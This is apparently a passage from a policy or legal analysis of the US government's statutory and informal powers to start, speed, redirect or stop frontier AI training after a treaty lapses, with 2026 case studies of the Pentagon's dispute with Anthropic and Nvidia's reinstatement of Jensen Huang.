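Money is the main limit. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, which is less than the four largest hyperscalers spend in a week. The fund that pays for Title III projects can carry over only $750 million in uncommitted money from year to year. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for 2027, but the largest items the Congressional Research Service lists are for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

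Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets officials demand information from companies and inspect their records. In October 2023, President Biden invoked this power and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP or acquiring a cluster of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model and the results of safety tests. Some critics objected that Congress had written the power to help officials assess industrial capacity, not to regulate AI safety. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the law allowed the requirement.

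A president could issue a similar order after a treaty lapsed, with a lower threshold if necessary. Biden's threshold was 100 times the training cap that Scher and colleagues propose, so a company could far exceed the old limits before it had to report. Under a treaty with inspectors, officials would already have much of this information. If the inspectors left when the treaty ended, a demand under Title VII would be the quickest way for officials to keep getting it.

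### Taking over a plant

The original DPA let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A narrower power remains in the Selective Service law, at 50 U.S.C. 3816. The president can order from a company articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for the Energy Department's atomic work. If the company refuses, or fails to deliver on time or give the order priority, the government can take immediate possession of its plant and run it. The government must pay fair compensation, and company officials who willfully refuse face up to three years in prison.

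The Selective Service law applies even when the DPA has lapsed. President George H. W. Bush relied partly on that law in January 1991 to keep military orders ahead of civilian ones, because the DPA had lapsed before the Gulf War. A separate statute allows similar orders, and the seizure of arms plants, when the country is at war or war is imminent.

The Selective Service law covers articles and materials, so it applies much more clearly to a chip factory than to a data center. A data center mostly provides a service, and a court might not accept that a trained model is an article or material. The law also requires Congress to have authorized the purchase for military use, and Congress has not done this for the Pentagon's AI arsenal. If Congress did fund that arsenal, a chip company that refused a military order could lose control of an American factory within days.

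### Foreign money, chips and customers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president broad control over transactions that involve foreign interests. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block payments, imports and other dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. An order can take effect the same day. Congress can pass a joint resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto it.

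The law does not apply to a purely American company that trains a model on its own chips for American customers, but few large AI projects are free of foreign ties. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, foreign investors own shares in data centers, and foreign customers rent computing capacity. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules under this law that would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a powerful model. To slow a breakout, a president could block imports of new chips, but the same order could not shut off chips already in the country.

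Courts have begun to read the law more narrowly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president's power under the law to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs. The law exempts information and informational materials, and a company would probably argue that this exemption covers a model's weights, the numbers a developer produces by training it.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to send chips, software or technical information abroad, even without an emergency. It can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule, as it did to Nvidia in 2025. These controls could keep chips and finished models in the United States, but they do not govern how an American company uses its chips at home.

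Export controls could still slow domestic work by restricting foreign researchers. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even when both sides are in the same California office. A strict rule could therefore force a company to get licenses for its foreign researchers or move them off the project. The government would have even more power over companies with data centers abroad. Under Plan A, for example, it could refuse to license chips for the American data centers in Mongolia.

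### Emergency electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants and grid operators to generate, deliver or transmit electricity. The secretary can use this power only during a war or an emergency, such as a shortage of electricity or a sudden increase in demand, but doesn't have to give notice or hold a hearing first. An order that conflicts with environmental law lasts no more than 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

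The Energy Department has recently used this power far more freely than before. In May 2025, eight days before a 1.4-gigawatt coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to stay open, and later renewed the order. Michigan's attorney general challenged the department's claim of an emergency. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department allowed the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centers.

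An old plant of that size could support a site like the one in Abilene, Texas, if power lines could carry the electricity there. The secretary might also divert electricity from data centers during a shortage, which would slow training. Using this authority to stop a training run for some other reason would be much harder to defend, because the section is meant for electricity emergencies.

The government could also use the DPA to help with power supplies. In September 2026 Trump let the Interior and Energy departments use certain energy powers under the act independently of each other, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). In December the Interior Department issued procedures for energy orders, based on the Energy Department's existing rules, as reported in Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense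 Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). Officials could use these powers to require suppliers to fill orders for a power plant's fuel or equipment before other orders.

### Excluding a company from government work

The Pentagon can exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive systems if it finds a supply-chain risk, legally defined as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. Officials must put their reasons in writing, find that milder measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. Other agencies have a similar power under a 2018 law.

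A designation can take effect quickly and frighten other customers, but it does not require a company to do anything. It cannot stop the company from training models or selling them to people who do no business with the government. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in 2026 raised the question of whether officials can use a law about foreign sabotage against an American company that disagrees with them.

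### What the Constitution allows

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on his powers as president and commander in chief instead of the Selective Service law or the requisition power then in the DPA, because the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using either. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not seize the mills without authority from Congress.

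Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. A president has the most power when Congress has authorized his action, less certain power when Congress has said nothing, and the least when he acts against Congress's wishes. If a president seized a data center outside the terms of the Selective Service law, the company could argue that Congress declined to give him that power when it let the requisition title expire in 1953. The government would answer that letting the title expire did not forbid such seizures.

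A seizure can have lasting effects even if a court later ends it. A district judge ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills three weeks after he ordered it, and the Supreme Court settled the matter five weeks later. With a million H100-equivalents, officials could finish a large training run in less than three weeks. A judge could act faster than in 1952, but officials would still have the knowledge they had gained after a court ordered them to return the building.

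The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it lawfully seizes private property. This requirement makes a seizure more expensive but seldom prevents it, because the owner can usually sue for payment afterward. The Supreme Court applied the rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so a developer forced to reveal its methods or weights might have a claim. The amount could be enormous and very hard to calculate. A model's value depends partly on rivals not having it, and nobody knows what a model about to start a breakout would be worth.

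The First Amendment might protect the code. Federal courts have held that computer code can be speech, but they have also let the government regulate what code does. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued, among other objections, that this would be compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone, so the case ended without a ruling on that argument. An AI company told to remove a model's refusals could argue the same thing and add that the refusals express the company's own judgment. The government would reply that it was buying a tool, and that customers may specify what a tool should do.

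### Can the DPA make a company train, change or hand over a model?

This question became practical in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic drop restrictions on military use of its models. Much of the disagreement comes from treating several different demands as one.

The government has the strongest legal case when it demands a service that a company already sells. If a developer rents access to a model to thousands of businesses, officials can probably require it to serve the military first. The Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods, and courts usually defer to the president about what the national defense requires. It is less clear whether the military must accept the developer's usage rules. A company may insist on its regular terms of sale, and it would argue that these include the rules. Officials would argue that the rules defeat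 the purpose of the order.

A demand to train a new model, or retrain an old one, goes further. Supporters of a broad reading point out that the DPA lets the president choose anyone he finds "capable" of doing the work, even if the company doesn't already sell the product. In the 1960s the government used the DPA to make chemical companies produce the herbicide Agent Orange to a military formula. The companies later asked the government to cover the cost of settling veterans' lawsuits, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). In March 2020 Trump ordered officials to use the DPA to make General Motors build ventilators, which it did not normally make.

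Opponents reply that Commerce's rules let a company refuse to supply something it doesn't sell. General Motors was already planning to build ventilators with another company and accepted the contract, so no court had to decide whether the government could have forced it to. Opponents also doubt that Congress meant a 1950 law about supplies to authorize control over the design of AI. In recent years the Supreme Court has required clear authority from Congress before letting the executive branch decide questions of great economic and political importance, and it might do so here. These objections seem stronger against orders for fundamental changes to a model, such as removing all its safeguards, than against orders for routine adjustments that the developer already makes for paying customers.

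An order to hand over the weights would be hardest to justify under Title I if the company had never sold or licensed them. The government would be taking a permanent copy of the company's most valuable property, not just moving ahead of other customers, and that looks much like using the requisition power that expired in 1953. A company that had already installed its weights on secure government computers would have a weaker objection, since it could not claim that it had never supplied them.

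The act also excludes employment contracts, so officials can order a company to train a model but cannot use Title I to make a particular engineer do the work. If a hundred essential researchers resigned in protest, the company might no longer be able to fill the order.

### An order for a cloud company's chips

Suppose a treaty has lapsed, the Defense Production Act is in force, and the Pentagon wants to train a model using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but has no suitable cluster. A cloud company has a million H100-equivalents, most of which it rents to AI developers and other businesses.

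The run would take about 48 days on 300,000 of the chips at the 40% utilization assumed earlier. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the computing time would cost about $870 million, a small sum for the Pentagon. The Pentagon must first decide that the project is necessary or appropriate for national defense. It also needs money appropriated by Congress, because a rated order does not provide funding. A stopgap funding law would usually rule out a new project.

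The defense secretary gives the order a DX rating, and the company has 10 working days to answer. It accepts, moves other customers' work and gives the Pentagon the chips. If it uses all the time allowed and every connection works immediately, the run ends about nine weeks after the order arrives. The company can also pass the rating to its suppliers, which must fill the company's orders for networking equipment before ordinary ones.

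The company would probably object to specific terms before it challenged the whole order. It could ask the Commerce Department for an exception if, say, taking 300,000 chips would interrupt a hospital system, but it would normally have to comply while it waited. In court, a judge would probably decide that money could compensate the company for lost rent, and would hesitate to block a military project. The government would likely win if the Pentagon paid the usual price for a service the company already offered.

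A developer that uses all its chips for its own models would be harder for the government to command than a hyperscaler that rents out much of its capacity. Commerce's rules generally let a supplier reject an order for something it produces only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. Officials might try to get around this with an allocation order, but that would bring the case closer to a dispute over control of the company's business.

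The displaced AI developers would have few remedies. The DPA protects the cloud company from paying damages for delays caused by a rated order. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a buyer who lost a valuable steel contract because the government had requisitioned the steelmaker's output. A developer might do better if it could show that officials had chosen its chips to punish it for its public views, but winning a year later would not make up for the lost time.

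### The powers by use

The table compares what each power could do in a breakout. "Output" includes chip time, new chips and finished models.

| Power | Start a breakout | Speed it up | Redirect its output | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priority orders | Order a run from a company that sells such work | Put chips and equipment first in the queue | Claim services already on sale | Displace other work |
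| DPA allocation | No | Reserve capacity | Assign chips to chosen uses | Limit chips for training, if courts agree |
| DPA funding | Pay a willing company | Expand production over months or years | Set contract terms | Withdraw money |
| DPA information demands | No | No | No | Warn officials |
| Selective Service law | Order military goods | Put those goods first | Seize a plant after a refusal | Take over a plant, if a refusal allows it |
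| Emergency economic powers | No | No | Keep it from foreigners | Block foreign chips, money and customers |
| Export controls | No | Leave more chips for American buyers | Keep it in the country | Slow work abroad or by foreign staff |
| Emergency electricity orders | No | Keep power plants open | No | Cut power in a real shortage |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | No | No | No | End government work only |

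If companies already wanted a breakout, the federal government would hardly need the power to start one. Removing the treaty's limits, and any American law that enforced them, would do more than a rated order. An order would also achieve little if the treaty had left the companies without suitable clusters or staff.

The government has only weak powers to stop a training run. Its allocation power comes closest, but the president would have to argue that training used up scarce chips that national defense needed. That argument would work if the military wanted the chips, but it would be strained if officials only thought the new model was too dangerous to train, because the findings the president must make are about shortages.

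### Are these powers secondary?

If companies are already spending more than $700 billion a year, the government's power to increase production is secondary, because an order cannot overcome a shortage of chips. The administration's attempt to increase fuel supplies in October met a similar limit. It offered up to $150 million under Title III, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), and the department predicted millions more gallons a day. But refineries were already running close to capacity. Tom Kloza, an adviser to Gulf Oil, said in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* that production could not rise "regardless of political will," although the money might speed up some expansions later.

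The supply of AI chips would be harder to increase than the supply of fuel because memory is nearly sold out through 2028. A rated order can require an American chip designer to fill the Pentagon's orders before Google's, but it does not bind factories in Taiwan or South Korea. If officials gave every AI project the highest rating, none would have priority over the others.

The 2020 ventilator order is a more favorable case for the Defense Production Act. Within two weeks of Trump's order, General Motors received a federal contract to deliver 30,000 machines by the end of August. The act was only partly responsible, because public pressure, federal money and a willing company also helped. An advanced chip factory, by contrast, takes years to build, and much of its equipment comes from a few specialized suppliers.

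Production funding would matter more after a treaty had shrunk the chip industry, because Title III lets the government promise to buy what reopened factories make. If Congress provided enough money, those promises could support the factories as private demand does now.

However, the government can redirect output by claiming the use of data centers it doesn't own. In the example above, the Pentagon gets a training run 500 times larger than the proposed treaty cap for less than $1 billion, while companies have paid to build the cluster. The more capacity companies build and rent to others, the more officials can claim at short notice. Private spending would therefore make the government's powers less important for expanding supply and more useful for deciding who uses it.

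## How has Washington's leverage over AI companies worked in practice?

In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. It also reportedly considered using the act against Nvidia, though it denies this. It did not issue an order in either case. Officials relied instead on contracts, public threats and private persuasion. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and sued, while Nvidia's board did what President Trump wanted five days after ruling it out.

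### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That fall, officials insisted that the military and its contractors be free to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out this history, most of which neither side disputes.

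Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. It offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but refused to let a supplier veto military decisions. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Once the military had installed Claude, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down, or see how the military used it.

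On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that the company was essential to it.

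Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off access within hours. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

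The government kept dealing with Anthropic, however. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, called it an unacceptable national security threat in a memo on March 2. Two days later he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here". In April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and offered it to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it. News reports that Anthropic submitted to the court described the National Security Agency and NASA deploying the model.

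### Two designations and two court rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation in March | Left it in force in April |
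| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |
| Position in late November | The Pentagon may not enforce it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. Officials had also given the company no chance to respond beforehand. During the case, the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery and conceded that the technology was no riskier than similar AI models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press. Lin held that such distrust did not meet a legal definition about sabotage by an adversary. She took Michael's email and the threat to use the Defense Production Act as signs that officials did not truly fear sabotage.

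Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government had already retreated from that position when Justice Department lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and her order still allows the Pentagon to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

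The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that any person might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read this to mean that the government did not need to prove a bad motive. The question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law, but they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that officials considered lawful and necessary. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, send updates.

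Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a company's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not a supply-chain risk under the law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The administration replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,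 2026).

The Pentagon's supporters see the case as one about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agrees that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty military planners face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a sensible reason to choose a different supplier, but a less persuasive reason to punish Anthropic's other customers, as Hegseth's first announcement would have done.

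Anthropic never accepted the contract terms the Pentagon demanded, although it told the court that reinstating all the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue and half or more of its revenue from military contractors and related clients. It still went public in November. A developer with fewer private customers might have given in. If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, the same threat will be more credible against the next company, because officials will have a precedent for carrying it out.

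The dispute also showed that the military still depends on a developer after receiving its model. The Pentagon could keep running its installed copy of Claude without Anthropic's permission. But developers cannot update a model like ordinary software, so Anthropic would have to train a replacement. In a breakout, where each new model might be far more capable than the last, the government would need the company's cooperation again within months.

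### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, so American developers would depend on it heavily in any breakout. Its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. The FBI was investigating, the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion, and the Chinese government denied that she was one. IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors* reports that the board accepted his resignation on November 11. On November 17 the chairman said the directors did not intend to bring him back, but on November 22 they voted unanimously to do so.

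Between those two decisions, Trump publicly called for Huang's return and sent Vice President JD Vance to help arrange it. Vance spoke privately with Huang and helped get the directors an assurance that the administration did not consider him a security threat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. Nvidia acknowledged that its board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and relied on it in concluding that Huang posed no security risk, according to a company statement quoted in Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*.

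The news site Semafor reported that Trump also joined a board meeting by phone. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* says he confirmed this, but WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that he declined to say whether he had. Trump took credit for the result, telling CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do," as quoted by Boyle, Green and Trentmann in *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers*.

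Three days after the announcement, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had considered using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board. The act does not let a president choose a company's chief executive, but one of the paper's three sources said officials could have used it to move more of Nvidia's production to military projects, which would have reduced its profits. A Pentagon official denied that any such discussions took place and said that neither Hegseth nor his senior deputies had proposed it.

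Nobody has resolved the conflict between these anonymous accounts and the official denial. Even if the officials discussed the idea, neither The Jerusalem Post nor Tom's Hardware reports that the directors heard about it, so it may have had no effect on their vote. Such an order would also have been vulnerable in court, because Nvidia could have argued that the military need was a pretext, much as Anthropic successfully argued in San Francisco about its designation.

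The directors had their own reasons to change their minds. Some employees and prominent people in Silicon Valley wanted Huang back, and investors evidently did too, since Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31% on the day of the announcement. The administration added an official assurance about national security, which none of these people could give. The board still kept its own inquiry open and created a committee to oversee national security and export controls, and three House committees planned to interview Huang. Trump said a pardon was "always an option".

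John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, told Boyle and colleagues that Nvidia's board seemed to be run "out of the hip pocket of the White House". The episode shows that a president can change a very large company's decision within days. But Nvidia's chief executive, many employees and most shareholders seemed to want what the president was asking the board to do, so the episode is weak evidence that he could have made the company accept a serious loss.

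### The threat over data centers abroad

At a news conference on November 20, Trump made a demand that could cost companies much more. He threatened "tremendous penalties" against American companies that build data centers in other countries, saying China would otherwise take all the data centers. The L.A. Times article *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* mentions no law he would use, no amount and no starting date.

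Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would spend about $220 billion outside the United States in 2026 if about 30% of their capital spending goes abroad, as Epoch AI's assumption implies. They could not simply move every project home, because some foreign customers want their data kept in their own countries and the companies have contracts with foreign landlords, power suppliers and governments.

Two weeks is too short to judge the threat, because companies plan data centers years ahead. Cancelled projects or a new rule on chip exports would suggest he meant it. Companies might also put off announcing foreign sites until they knew more, which would give him some of what he wanted without his imposing any penalty.

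If companies did build more at home, Washington could control them more easily in a breakout. Officials can order an American data center to put military work first, but they have to negotiate with the host government over one abroad. The policy would fit badly with Plan A, a treaty under which American companies would build most of their new data centers in Mongolia. A president who wanted that treaty would have to push companies to build abroad instead.

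### Shares, payments and voluntary promises

The government has also used milder methods, beginning with the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House a few days later and kept his job. Later that month, the government agreed to buy about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded Intel, mostly in grants under a 2022 law to support chipmaking.

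The federal stake in Intel gives Washington less control than its size suggests. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also gained a financial reason to want Intel's share price to rise. There has since been talk in Washington of federal stakes in AI laboratories, and there are reports of a list of "national champions". A passive stake in a laboratory on similar terms would not let officials start or stop a training run, or even require the laboratory to tell them that one had begun.

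Export licenses have given the government more direct bargaining power. In April 2025 it began requiring a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licenses. Critics pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export control law forbids license fees. The companies had little reason to sue, since they might have lost the licenses by winning. Chinese officials then discouraged purchases of the H20, so the deal led to few sales.

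In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The administration put this into effect the next month through a tariff on certain chips that pass through the United States. In both deals, the companies accepted unusual terms to get something they wanted, and the government relaxed a restriction it had justified on security grounds. Receiving a share of the revenue could make officials more reluctant to block sales later, even during a breakout, when they might want to keep every advanced chip in the country.

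On September 29, 2026, Trump announced a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic signed four days after it lost in the D.C. Circuit. The companies evidently thought it worthwhile to be seen cooperating. The accord is not legally enforceable, but a company that broke it would risk bad publicity and the president's anger.

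Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies, and Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and its report is due around February 2027.

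A task force's members already control investigations, military contracts and intelligence, so they could coordinate pressure on a company that now deals with each agency separately. Forming a task force gives them no new legal powers, but in a breakout, coordination might save the time officials would otherwise spend working out who was in charge.

### Does Washington need the law, or does it need the companies?

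Trump has gotten companies to act without a formal order so often that some observers see informal power as his main instrument. Columbia law professor Jeffrey Gordon calls the approach "Presidentialism". The historian Tevi Troy told Boyle and colleagues that Trump would probably court business leaders even more under a Democratic Congress, since he can make deals with them without lawmakers. An AI company may need an export license, a military contract and merger approval from the same administration, so it may worry that fighting over one would put the others at risk.

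On this view, the Anthropic case is misleading because it became public. Companies that give in privately leave no court record, and officials have no reason to use a doubtful legal power against a company that has already agreed. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If that was true, his leverage over the rest of the industry was greater than one would infer from the Anthropic dispute.

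The same events can support the opposite conclusion, that Washington depends on the companies. On the day Trump first urged Nvidia to take Huang back, a sell-off in AI shares pulled the S&P 500 down by 3.7%. When a reporter asked whether the fall in Nvidia's shares had influenced him, he answered "Probably so", but said the long term mattered more (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*). CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* describes a weekend of planning by administration officials, who were also worried about the economy. A president who feels responsible for share prices may help AI companies when they are in trouble and hesitate to order anything that would frighten their investors.

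Anthropic had a different kind of protection, because the government wanted its technology. Officials kept negotiating with the company after labeling it a threat, and within weeks they were discussing Mythos. The Pentagon could replace Claude for many tasks, but it would have much less choice in a breakout if one developer were clearly ahead.

In all these episodes, the government asked for things that were easier for companies to grant than a halt. It wanted broader use of a finished model, a popular executive's return, a share of revenue, a signature and more construction at home. None of the episodes required a company to build a frontier system or stop training one, and the developers that paused work in 2026 chose to do so themselves. An order to stop during a breakout would require a company to give up its lead while its rivals kept going, and would probably hurt the stock market.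 There is therefore much stronger evidence that Washington can informally get companies to meet demands that suit investors than that it can get them to slow down.

A president might still make that demand if he were frightened enough, and a company might agree if its executives were also frightened. Congress could also apply pressure that the White House did not want. After Nvidia reinstated Huang, Senator Chuck Schumer promised that Democrats would investigate the company and the administration. They will be able to subpoena executives from January, so a company that has satisfied the president may still have to answer to lawmakers.

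## Who would control the pace of a breakout?

The government would have the most control over when a breakout started, less over how fast it went, and the least over whether it stopped. A company that trains a model above a legal cap breaks the law, and only officials can lift the cap. Once the breakout began, competition among several companies would set the speed. It would stop only if the companies agreed to stop or the president ordered a slowdown, and Donald Trump has so far refused to consider ordering one.

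### Who can end the limits?

A treaty is a promise between governments, so a treaty's cap on training runs would not bind Google or Microsoft until Congress or the president put it into American law. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts do not automatically enforce treaty obligations. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to ban chemical weapons, and a separate 1998 American law makes it a crime for a person or company to produce them.

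The president can probably withdraw the country from a treaty without Congress's approval. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but doesn't mention leaving one. In December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would end its defense treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices called the dispute a political question that courts should not answer. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case premature because Congress as a whole had not opposed Carter.

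President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking Congress. The treaty had limited American and Soviet missile defenses since 1972. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Thirty-two House members sued, but a federal judge dismissed their case in December 2002.

Congress has tried to limit the president's power to leave treaties. A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but courts have not ruled on it. Congress also required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over its members. In 2020 the first Trump administration gave notice without waiting, and government lawyers later called the requirement unconstitutional. A president could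 probably leave an AI treaty before any court blocked the withdrawal.

The domestic cap might not end at the same time. That would depend on how Washington had imposed it.

| Form of the domestic cap | What would end it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Statute with no end date | Repeal | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of Congress over a veto |
| Statute that applies only while the treaty is in force | The end of the treaty | The president, another government or the calendar |
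| Agency regulation | A new rule, usually after months of procedure | The president's appointees |
| Executive order under an existing law | A new order, the same day | The president |

If the statute were permanent, companies would still be bound after the treaty ended, and Congress would have a say in whether a breakout began. But the president might not enforce the law. A ban on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok took effect in January 2025, and Trump told the Justice Department the next day not to enforce it. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores a few weeks later, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be liable. An AI company might be more cautious, because a later president could still prosecute it, but the precedent suggests that a promise from the administration can be enough to persuade companies to go ahead.

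The government's firmest control is over when a breakout starts, because officials only have to leave a prohibition in place and don't need to own chips or persuade executives. A company that ignored the prohibition would risk prosecution and could lose its government contracts and access to export licenses. But if the domestic cap ends with the treaty, the government can use this control only once. All the companies could then start on the same day, and officials who wanted them to wait would have to use compulsory powers that courts have rarely applied to AI. Congress could avoid this by passing a separate law that raised the cap in steps after the treaty ended, or that required a license for each large run.

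The federal government might not choose when the cap on training ends. If the American statute applied only while the treaty was in force, China could free American companies from the cap by abandoning the treaty. However the cap ended, a company without customers, staff or suitable clusters could stay idle for months afterward.

### Industry pressure and the Shearer affair

Companies that stood to profit from the end of a treaty would have reason to help end it. American shipbuilders did something similar a century ago. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit the cruisers and smaller warships that an earlier naval treaty had left unrestricted. Three American shipbuilding companies paid William Shearer, a publicist who wanted a larger navy, to attend. He entertained journalists, supplied them with figures and anti-British material, and worked against an agreement.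 The conference failed that August.

The public did not learn who had paid Shearer until 1929, when he sued the companies for more than $250,000 that he said they still owed him. President Hoover condemned the arrangement, and a Senate committee investigated. The companies said they had hired Shearer only to observe.

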